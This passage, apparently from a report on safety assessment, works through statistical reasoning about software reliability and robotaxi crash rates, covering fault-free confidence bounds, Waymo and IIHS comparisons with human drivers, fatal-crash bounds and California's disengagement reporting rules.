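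In the worst case, a monitor that meets its target makes only one kind of mistake, and the observed failure was of the other kind, so the failure proves that the monitor does not meet its target. Few engineers would believe something so extreme, so the infinite answer is not a practical forecast. But it exposes an error in the simpler calculation, which looks conservative only because it leaves out something relevant. When the log doesn't give the types of mistake, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

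They also relax the assumption that decisions are independent. Dangerous conditions may come in clusters, so a monitor might make a long series of correct decisions simply because the driving was easy. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, her worst-case confidence rises at first as successes accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. She would expect a very long run without failures from an excellent monitor, but also from a poor one still in a stretch of easy conditions.

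### A channel that may be perfect

Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of separately written programs. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gets around this problem by using confidence that one of the programs is fault-free, which is most plausible when that program is very simple. The idea came from Sizewell B, where either the complex software or the simple hard-wired backup could shut down the reactor.

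The complex channel, A, will sometimes fail, and the assessor estimates how often. For the simple channel, B, she estimates the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The whole system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if B is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance that the system fails on a given demand is therefore at most the chance that A fails on it and B is imperfect.

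These two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is imperfect depends on its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the assessor already knows how often A fails, learning that B is imperfect gives her no reason to change her estimate of the chance that A will fail on this demand. This reasoning does not apply to two ordinary channels, because a failure of one is evidence that the demand is difficult, and the other is also more likely to fail on a difficult demand.

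In practice she doesn't know either probability exactly, and her beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in testing, she may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for causes common to both channels, and assuming that the system certainly fails if such a cause exists. The chance of failure on a demand is then at most

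C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure probability and 1 in 100 for the probability that B is imperfect, which gives about 2 in 100,000 for the whole system. Engineers could test A to 1 in 1,000 with a few thousand demands, whereas testing the whole system to 2 in 100,000 would take about 150,000. Improving the channels further would help little. If the figures for A and B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

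Common causes of failure do occur. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The aircraft used whichever of its two fuel-management computers it rated as healthier, but that computer could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system did not pass on its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health.

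Zhao and colleagues assume a similar design when they suppose 90% confidence in a self-driving car. Machine learning does the driving, and a simpler subsystem, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, brings the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong. This is convincing for the stopping mechanism but less so for the part that decides when to stop, which may have to recognise pedestrians and predict what other drivers will do. Salako and Muhammad assume from the start that their monitor is imperfect.

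### How much rests on the prior

An objection to all of these methods is that their results depend mostly on the assessor's prior. In the example with 1,000 demands, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about 110 in 100,000 if the assessor starts with 10% confidence that the program is fault-free. It is 28 in 100,000 if she starts with 50%, and 0.4 in 100,000 if she starts with 99%. For the self-driving cars, an assessor who starts 95% confident that they are 100 times safer than human drivers needs no road testing to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe.

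Strigini and Povyakalo accept that confidence that software has no faults is hard to justify. An assessor might cite earlier products that the same team developed in the same way and in which no faults appeared, or experience of what share of faults a verification method catches. But the earlier products may have had faults that never appeared. They answer that the assessor can assume a very small failure probability instead of zero and still get useful predictions. They also admit that few organisations have collected the records needed. Experts' judgement is a poor substitute, since people become good at estimating probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do, but specialists in critical software see few products and very few failures.

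A single failure proves that the program has a fault and so destroys the confidence that it had none. Another complaint is that this makes the argument fragile, but Strigini and Povyakalo consider it an advantage. When a product believed to be practically free of design faults suffers a failure that may come from its design, engineers normally take it out of service and investigate rather than just add more failure-free hours to the record.

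The best defence of CBI is that the alternatives also depend on earlier beliefs, usually less openly. CBI needs only one or two numbers instead of a whole curve, and a regulator can question them and repeat the calculation with less favourable ones. It can't show that 90% is the right number. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to check whether confidence in fault-freeness gained by following a software standard leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation. Without such results for the type of software in question, a regulator has good reason to try 50% as well as 90%, and to be wary of any safety claim that holds only at 90%.

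## Crash rates of deployed robotaxis

Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test without a death would need. Injury crashes are common enough over that distance for an assessor to estimate their rate directly, without relying much on a prior. A human crash rate that covers the same kinds of crashes and roads is harder to find.

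### Building a fair comparison

Robotaxi crash counts come from reports to NHTSA. Since 2021 the agency's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any contact that caused damage. Crash counts for human drivers come from police records, and people rarely report a scratch to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 60% of American property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

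This difference in counting rules can reverse the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), lists 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars on public roads from 2021 to 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in those years, so its cars had about 7.4 crashes per million miles, almost twice the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. When Teoh and colleagues excluded crashes too minor for an ordinary person to report, 64 remained, and Waymo's rate fell to less than a third of the human rate.

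A fair comparison also requires counting crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company reports each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a robotaxi exactly as safe as the average human driver look almost 80% more dangerous.

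The human benchmark should come from the places and road types where the robotaxis drive. Waymo uses police records from the counties it serves and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. For San Francisco County, Kusano and colleagues give a rate of 3.98 vehicles in police-reported injury crashes per million miles, or 5.82 with unreported crashes included. Waymo's current benchmark for the city, which also includes the neighborhood weighting, is 6.71. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they raise the human rate by more than two-thirds, and the allowance for unreported crashes is a national estimate that may not fit San Francisco.

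Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and elsewhere have set out good practice for such studies in the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the checklist calls for matching crash outcomes and mileage on geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain, which means the places, speeds and weather a system is designed for. The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can mean different gains in safety. An increase from 750,000 to a million miles per crash cuts the crash rate by a quarter, while an increase from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts it by half.

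NHTSA narrowed its reporting rule in June 2025. Companies must now report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000, or at any level of damage if the robotaxi struck something or no other vehicle was involved. No data on human drivers use a damage threshold that depends on which vehicle struck the other, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with human ones. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment.

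### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Its percentages imply 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because there are so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99% if the human rate is treated as exact. For crashes with any reported injury, the corresponding counts are about 183 and 1,024, a reduction of 82% with an interval of 79% to 85%.

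The table breaks these results down by city. The intervals and the counts of serious crashes are calculated from Waymo's published rates.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) | Serious or fatal crashes: Waymo / expected of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% (62–78%) | 1 / 10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% (87–93%) | 2 / 33 |
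| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% (55–74%) | 0 / 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% (71–92%) | 0 / 4 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% (74–95%) | 0 / 2 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) | 3 / 58 |

Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall result depends heavily on that city's benchmark. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%.

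Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but this is weak evidence so far. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes there, and an equally safe fleet would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's previous figures, which ran to December 2025, also imply 3 serious or fatal crashes, over 170.7 million miles. The company therefore added 100 million miles with no more such crashes in its count, where human drivers would have had about 20. Delays in identifying serious crashes may partly explain this, because Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. But even if ten serious crashes were missing, the total would be 13, which is 78% lower than the 58 expected for human drivers.

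### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies file updates and sometimes two companies report the same crash. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also excluded two that were described in too little detail to judge, which left 736.

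The three authors read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They accepted an answer when two agreed, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. They did not use repair costs, since a light bump can destroy an expensive sensor on a robotaxi. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and treated both groups as reportable, for a total of 22% of the 736 crashes. Waymo had 89 of the reportable crashes, 64 of them in driverless cars.

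| Area | Reportable Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles and is compatible with a rate anywhere from one-eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

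The pooled human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive the most miles, but Waymo did about a third of its driving in San Francisco. This difference has little effect on the result. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an overall reduction of 67%.

The judgement about which crashes are reportable matters more. Counting only the 25 driverless crashes marked "yes" would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to the federal reports. On a set of crashes chosen to match the IIHS study, the model classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If the same excess applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, Waymo's rate would be only about 60% lower than the human rate.

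Teoh and colleagues think they probably counted too many crashes, because the federal data record police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they marked "yes". But the data also record it in 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. That makes about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted as reportable, so their count may be less cautious than they suggest. Kusano and colleagues used actual police reports instead of a judgement and found a smaller reduction of 55% over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles.

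### Why the two methods agree, except in San Francisco

To correct for unreported human crashes, Waymo adds an estimate of them to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS remove minor crashes from the robotaxi total. Either correction brings the thresholds for counting robotaxi and human crashes closer together. The two methods give nearly the same result for injury crashes, 82% and 81% fewer than human drivers. Waymo's method gives injury rates about two and a half times as high as the IIHS method for both robotaxis and people, so the ratio between them barely changes.

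The agreement suggests that neither correction is badly wrong. It is weaker evidence that the underlying data are accurate, since both studies rely on Waymo's mileage, the companies' crash reports and police records of human crashes.

In San Francisco, the IIHS study found that robotaxis had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap arises because only Waymo's figure is limited to injury crashes. The IIHS injury-crash rates for San Francisco are 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate is about 75% lower.

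Most of the remaining gap comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the crash rate for the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland, although Waymo was driving roughly within San Francisco County. Kusano and colleagues put the county's rate at 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 2.40 for the wider area. Against the county rate, the same 25 Waymo crashes would be a 73% reduction, close to the results for Phoenix and Los Angeles.

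According to Waymo, California's police records also leave out many crashes that only damaged property. The IIHS data are consistent with this, since injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes around San Francisco but 29% around Phoenix. Leaving out minor crashes makes human drivers look safer in comparisons that count crashes of every severity.

The 35% figure is therefore probably too low. Removing Waymo's allowance for unreported injuries would only lower its 90% reduction to about 85%. The 90% figure depends more on using the county's high crash rate, which seems the better match for where Waymo's cars drove.

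### Deaths

Neither study reports a separate comparison of fatal crashes, but the IIHS data make a rough one possible. They include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about 6 fatal crash involvements in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. (NHTSA's national rate would give 3 deaths over the same distance, but it counts people instead of vehicles and includes freeways.)

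The bounds from the earlier section on failure-free operation show what different counts would mean.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound (95%) per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 0.022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 50% lower |
| 1 | 0.017 | 21% lower |
| 2 | 0.023 | 5% higher |
| 3 | 0.029 | 30% higher |

Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers if it had no more than one fatal crash. With two, its estimated rate would be a third of the human rate, but the upper confidence bound would be slightly above the human rate.

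Waymo does not publish its number of fatal crashes separately, but there was at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned into a parking lot, fell into another car's path and died in the hospital. Unless a fatal crash is still waiting for a police report, there were at most three, because Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones. The result for fatal crashes depends on whether there was one or more than one, so a single missing police report could change it, though it would hardly affect the result for serious injuries.

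The human rate is uncertain too. The IIHS figure covers all roads except freeways, including fast suburban roads. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. If human drivers had half the average fatal crash rate on the streets Waymo uses, the expected number of fatal crashes would be 3 instead of 6, and even one would be too many to support the claim. Fatal crash rates also vary by city. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis have 8.4 times the fatal crash rate of those in Boston. Waymo considers a direct comparison of fatal crashes premature.

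Waymo's three serious crashes are too few to show that deaths have fallen by 95%, as serious crashes have. In the benchmarks for human drivers, about one in ten serious crashes is fatal. For Waymo, the share is at least one in three if the motorcyclist's crash is among the three. The difference could easily be chance, since three crashes that each had a one-in-ten risk of death would include at least one fatal crash 27% of the time.

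More driving should help fairly soon, since Waymo added about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. To get the upper bound below the human rate, it would need 286 million miles in total if its count of fatal crashes is two, or about 352 million if the count is three. Both figures assume no further fatal crashes and a distance chosen in advance.

### Empty cars, slower roads and average drivers

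A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. Teoh and colleagues found that 25 of those 31 were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 18 of the 33 occupied cars.

If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes, about 29 crashes instead of 21 would have involved a known or possible injury. Waymo's rate of such crashes would then be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Both rates count crashes of unknown severity as possible injuries. By this rough estimate, empty cars explain some of the reduction in injuries, but most of it remains. Waymo's airbag data support this, because its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were 82% less common than for human drivers.

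The results apply only to surface streets. Human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes on freeways, where Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison. Human drivers have lower fatal crash rates on freeways than on city streets, but robotaxis could have different problems there. In October 2025, a Waymo car that stopped on a San Francisco freeway contributed to a crash between two other vehicles. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes also omit vehicles that made no contact. This treats both groups the same way, but it can leave out harm that a robotaxi causes by stopping in a bad place.

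Time of day probably biases the comparison against Waymo. Human drivers do about 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rates are two to six times the average. Awan reports that the overnight share of Waymo's driving is about four times as large. If Waymo drove 6% of its miles in those hours, and the human crash rate then was four times the average, matching the human benchmark to Waymo's hours would raise it by about 14%. Waymo has made a time-matched comparison over 127 million miles and found 359 fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers, with 53% of the reduction between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

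The average human driver is also a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A crash rate below that average shows that replacing typical driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes. A regulator who wants robotaxis to match a sober, attentive driver needs a different benchmark, and nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers travel.

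Another weakness is that Waymo supplies its own mileage. A modest error would matter little for injuries, because the 68% difference in the IIHS study would disappear only if Waymo had driven about a third of the miles it reports. The same error could matter for deaths, where the bound is close to the human rate.

Finally, Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software. More than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026, so older, worse versions have less and less influence on the average. But a dangerous new version would be hard to detect in that average until it had driven many miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each software release as a change in the risk that an insurer covers, and warns that results from existing cities may not apply to a new one.

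### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims can be used to compare robotaxis with human drivers without relying on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues, whose results Jang summarizes, counted liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas, and two injury claims, 92% fewer. Two claims are a small sample, but human drivers would have had about 25, so the interval for the reduction in injury claims is still roughly 71% to 99%.

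The researchers also compared Waymo with human drivers of recent cars, which tend to have better safety equipment. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, so newer cars seem to explain little of Waymo's advantage. Claims data also has weaknesses. An injured person may take months to file a claim, and liability claims leave out many crashes that were clearly the other driver's fault. The insurer Swiss Re did this research with Waymo, again using the company's mileage.

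Jang avoided the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types in federal robotaxi reports with the mix in a national sample of police-reported human crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for robotaxis as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges cover different ways of deciding which crashes were serious enough to count.

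A smaller share of turning crashes does not by itself mean a lower rate. A robotaxi with as many turning crashes as a human driver but many more rear-end crashes would also have a smaller share. More rear-end crashes cannot explain the smaller share for Waymo's cars, because Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have over the same mileage, and 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes.

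Rear-end crashes are simpler to compare. Each two-vehicle crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck is one for human drivers as a group. Jang found a ratio of 0.12 for robotaxis, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23. That low ratio could be misleading if robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them unusually often. The IIHS study provides some evidence against this for Waymo, whose cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. That estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its interval just includes no difference.

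The same pattern appears in more recent crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Much of this evidence comes from the operators' own descriptions, which can affect whether a reader concludes that the robotaxi struck or was struck. Jang's language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact records to calculate the rear-end ratio.

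### Companies that publish no mileage

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Waymo, which Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* calls the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can count other companies' crashes but can't calculate their crash rates. Tesla also removes the descriptions from its crash reports. In China, Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

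Waymo's record is a poor guide to other companies' robotaxis. Waymo and Cruise, then its main competitor, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at about the same time. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared both with human Uber drivers, using mileage data from California regulators. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers' and Cruise's was higher, though the samples were too small for firm conclusions about either company.

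IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the current federal system cannot support continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require operators to report monthly mileage by location, with driverless and supervised driving separated, and to mark one main report for each crash. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for every operator without months of reading and notice sooner if a company's cars became more dangerous.

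## Disengagements, interventions and near misses

Few companies have driven nearly as far as Waymo, and a company that is still testing its cars has hardly any crashes to count. Engineers and regulators therefore also count events that come before harm, such as a test driver taking the wheel or two vehicles nearly touching. These events are common, so data accumulates quickly. Measuring any rate to within 20% takes about 96 events by Kalra and Paddock's method. If test drivers take over once every 1,000 miles, a company has that many events after 96,000 miles, whereas measuring the rate of deaths as precisely would take 8.8 billion miles.

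### From early events to harm

An engineer can estimate a crash rate from takeovers by multiplying the takeover rate by the share of takeovers that would otherwise have ended in a crash. This works only if she knows that share and it stays the same when the software, the drivers or the roads change.

Suppose a company's test drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. In 10 of those cases the car would have crashed, and in the other 90 it would not have. The next year the company tells its drivers to be less cautious, and the needless takeovers fall from 90 to 40. The company can now report 2,000 miles between takeovers instead of 1,000, although its software would still crash 10 times in 100,000 miles without a driver. If the new instructions also make a driver react too late in one of those 10 cases, the number of takeovers will have halved despite an extra crash.

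Needless takeovers are common. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a van running open-source software for 236 km on a suburban route in Germany and recorded 30 takeovers. In six of them, the van had been driving safely and legally, according to the logs. Six more happened because stationary vehicles were in the van's lane and the software couldn't determine whether to go around them. Twice, the computer lost its connection to the steering in the middle of a turn, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. A plain count gives all of these takeovers the same weight. Seegert and colleagues sorted them into five levels of severity, but they acknowledge that the sorting is subjective.

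### California's disengagement reports

In 2014, California began requiring annual reports from companies testing self-driving cars. Each company had to state how far its cars had driven autonomously and list every disengagement. Legally, a disengagement was a switch from autonomous to human control during testing, made when the technology had failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

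The definition left companies to judge when safety required a takeover, and they reported differently. For the first reporting period, which ended in November 2015, Tesla reported no disengagements. Bosch and GM Cruise described all of theirs as planned tests. Google, whose project later became Waymo, left out takeovers that it judged unnecessary for safety.

Journalists and campaigners nevertheless used the reports to judge the technology. In *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that a self-driving car had failed about every three hours. Developers disliked such readings. The law firm Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* quotes the head of one self-driving company calling the reports "woefully inadequate". The developers' complaint was reasonable, because a company that tests on difficult streets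 and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy will look worse than one that does neither.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog defended California's disengagement reports in *New CA Rules Make Dangerous Video Game Out of Robot Car Testing*. It called them "a window into the state of self-driving technology" and wanted similar disclosure for cars in public use. It also welcomed the state's decision to make eight companies supply more detail after they gave vague causes, such as "perception discrepancies", for 2017 disengagements.

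The last annual reports came out in February 2026. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". But Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* did compare companies. Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646, down from 2,044 a year earlier.

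Nuro had 244 disengagements in 2025, up from 103 in 2024, when it drove farther. The increase is too large to be luck, and a regulator would have good reason to ask the company about it. But the figures don't show that Zoox's software is three times as safe as Waymo's, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit. Waymo's figure therefore covers only 3.3 million miles of testing and leaves out its commercial service. As a company's software matures, more of its driving is done under a deployment permit and is left out of the count.

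California's first proposal for new rules kept the disengagement reports but made them monthly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. A revision in December 2025 removed them, and the final rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers.

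### Do disengagements predict crashes?

If disengagements were a good guide to crashes, the number of disengagements per crash would be similar across companies and years. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, collects California's reports from September 2014 to November 2016. The table regroups their data.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Crashes | Disengagements per crash |
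|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, to November 2015 | 424,332 | 341 | 9 | 38 |
| Google, following year | 635,868 | 123 | 16 | 8 |
| GM Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 14 | 20 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 135 | 1 | 135 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 572 | 1 | 572 |
| Mercedes-Benz and Bosch | 4,330 | 3,427 | 0 | – |
| All companies | 1,116,605 | 5,328 | 42 | 127 |

The overall figure of 127 disengagements per crash means very little. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch account for 64% of the disengagements but only 0.4% of the miles, and neither reported a crash. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* summarizes a later study of the California data, which covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes. Its ratio was about 1,290 disengagements per crash, about ten times the earlier figure.

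The ratio of disengagements to crashes was not stable even within Google. Its disengagements per mile fell by 76% in a year, while its crashes per mile rose slightly. At the first period's ratio, the second period's 123 disengagements would have implied about three crashes, but there were 16. This is probably because most of these crashes began with another driver's mistake. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, list ten crashes in the first period, nine of them Google's, and the self-driving car was not at fault in any. Disengagements might still predict the crashes that the software causes, but there were too few of those to check.

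Dixit and colleagues tested whether crashes rise with miles driven, and found a correlation of 0.73 between monthly miles and monthly crashes. They also report a correlation of 0.98 between the running totals, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks, because two totals that can only go up will nearly always be strongly correlated. Neither result concerns disengagements.

They also describe a more promising approach, in which Google replayed its 69 driver takeovers in a simulator to see what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Thirteen of the replays ended in a collision, so drivers apparently prevented one collision per 33,000 miles, compared with one actual crash per 47,000 miles. Simulation removes the need to assume a fixed ratio, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts what other people on the road would have done. Google's figure also leaves out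 the other 272 disengagements, which the software started.

Some disengagements are part of a crash. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 41 such crashes. In 19 the operator had taken over as a precaution, and in 16 the operator was reacting to someone else's reckless driving. Some of these disengagements never appeared in the companies' annual reports.

Some researchers still estimate crash rates from disengagement rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats one Waymo disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to a potential crash every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which assumes that between 1 in 12 and 1 in 50 disengagements would have been a crash. Applied to Waymo's 2025 rate of one disengagement per 19,234 miles, the same assumption gives a potential crash every 240,000 to 960,000 miles. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the number of disengagements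 per crash varied from 8 to 572 in the early California data.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, but they recommend studying the disengagements that were near misses so that engineers can find and correct flaws before they cause accidents. Engineers can learn from a single near miss without knowing how many disengagements occur per crash.

### California's new measure

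Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction, in the driving software or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the software from doing its part of the driving reliably "on a sustained basis". Companies testing with a driver report monthly, starting in August 2026. Reports are quarterly for makers of cars already on sale that drive themselves but need a person to take over on request.

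The new measure should remove many needless takeovers from the count, but it may also remove some of the most dangerous ones. In Seegert and colleagues' tests, the software lost track of a bus directly ahead and accelerated towards it. One company could argue that such a lapse doesn't count because it lasted only a moment and the software could have gone on driving afterwards, while another might report it as a software issue. The state's reporting template adds to the uncertainty by listing other road users' actions, weather and construction among the possible causes of a "system failure", although none of these is a malfunction.

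Companies therefore still decide what to count, and nobody yet knows how many system failures there are per crash. However, the new rules also cover cars in commercial service, which were exempt from disengagement reporting. Companies must report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must also report how far their commercial cars drive, which outsiders need to know to calculate crash rates.

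### Driver and software together

When a person supervises the software, a crash usually happens only if the software makes a dangerous mistake and the person doesn't correct it in time. Suppose the software makes such a mistake every 1,000 miles and an attentive driver misses one in 1,000 of them. The car will crash once in a million miles. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but drivers come to trust the software and miss one in 100, the crash rate will stay the same. Without a driver, the first version would crash every 1,000 miles and the second every 10,000, so the supervised crash rate reflects neither the improvement nor the remaining danger.

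Some evidence suggests that drivers relax. Banerjee and colleagues found that test drivers, trained professionals whose job was to pay attention, reacted more slowly as they covered more miles, though the correlations were weak (0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz). WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts* mentions a 2021 MIT study in which Tesla owners looked away from the road more often while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system.

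Tesla has published figures since 2018 in which cars using Autopilot crash less often per mile than cars in general. WHDH reports the objection that people mostly use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are rarer whoever is driving. Suppose every car crashes once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles on other streets. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, cars using it average 1.3 crashes per million miles. If 30% of other cars' miles are on highways, those cars average 3.1. Autopilot would then appear to prevent more than half of crashes, even though it has no effect on safety in this example.

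Some Tesla owners log their own interventions and pool the results online. This gives outsiders a count that doesn't depend on the company, but the volunteers choose when to use the system, and some take over sooner than others. If cautious owners leave the project, the average distance between interventions will increase even if the software stays the same.

### Near misses and hard braking

A computer can count near misses from the movements of the vehicles, without relying on a driver's decision. The most common measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car is 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres a second, the time to collision is two seconds.

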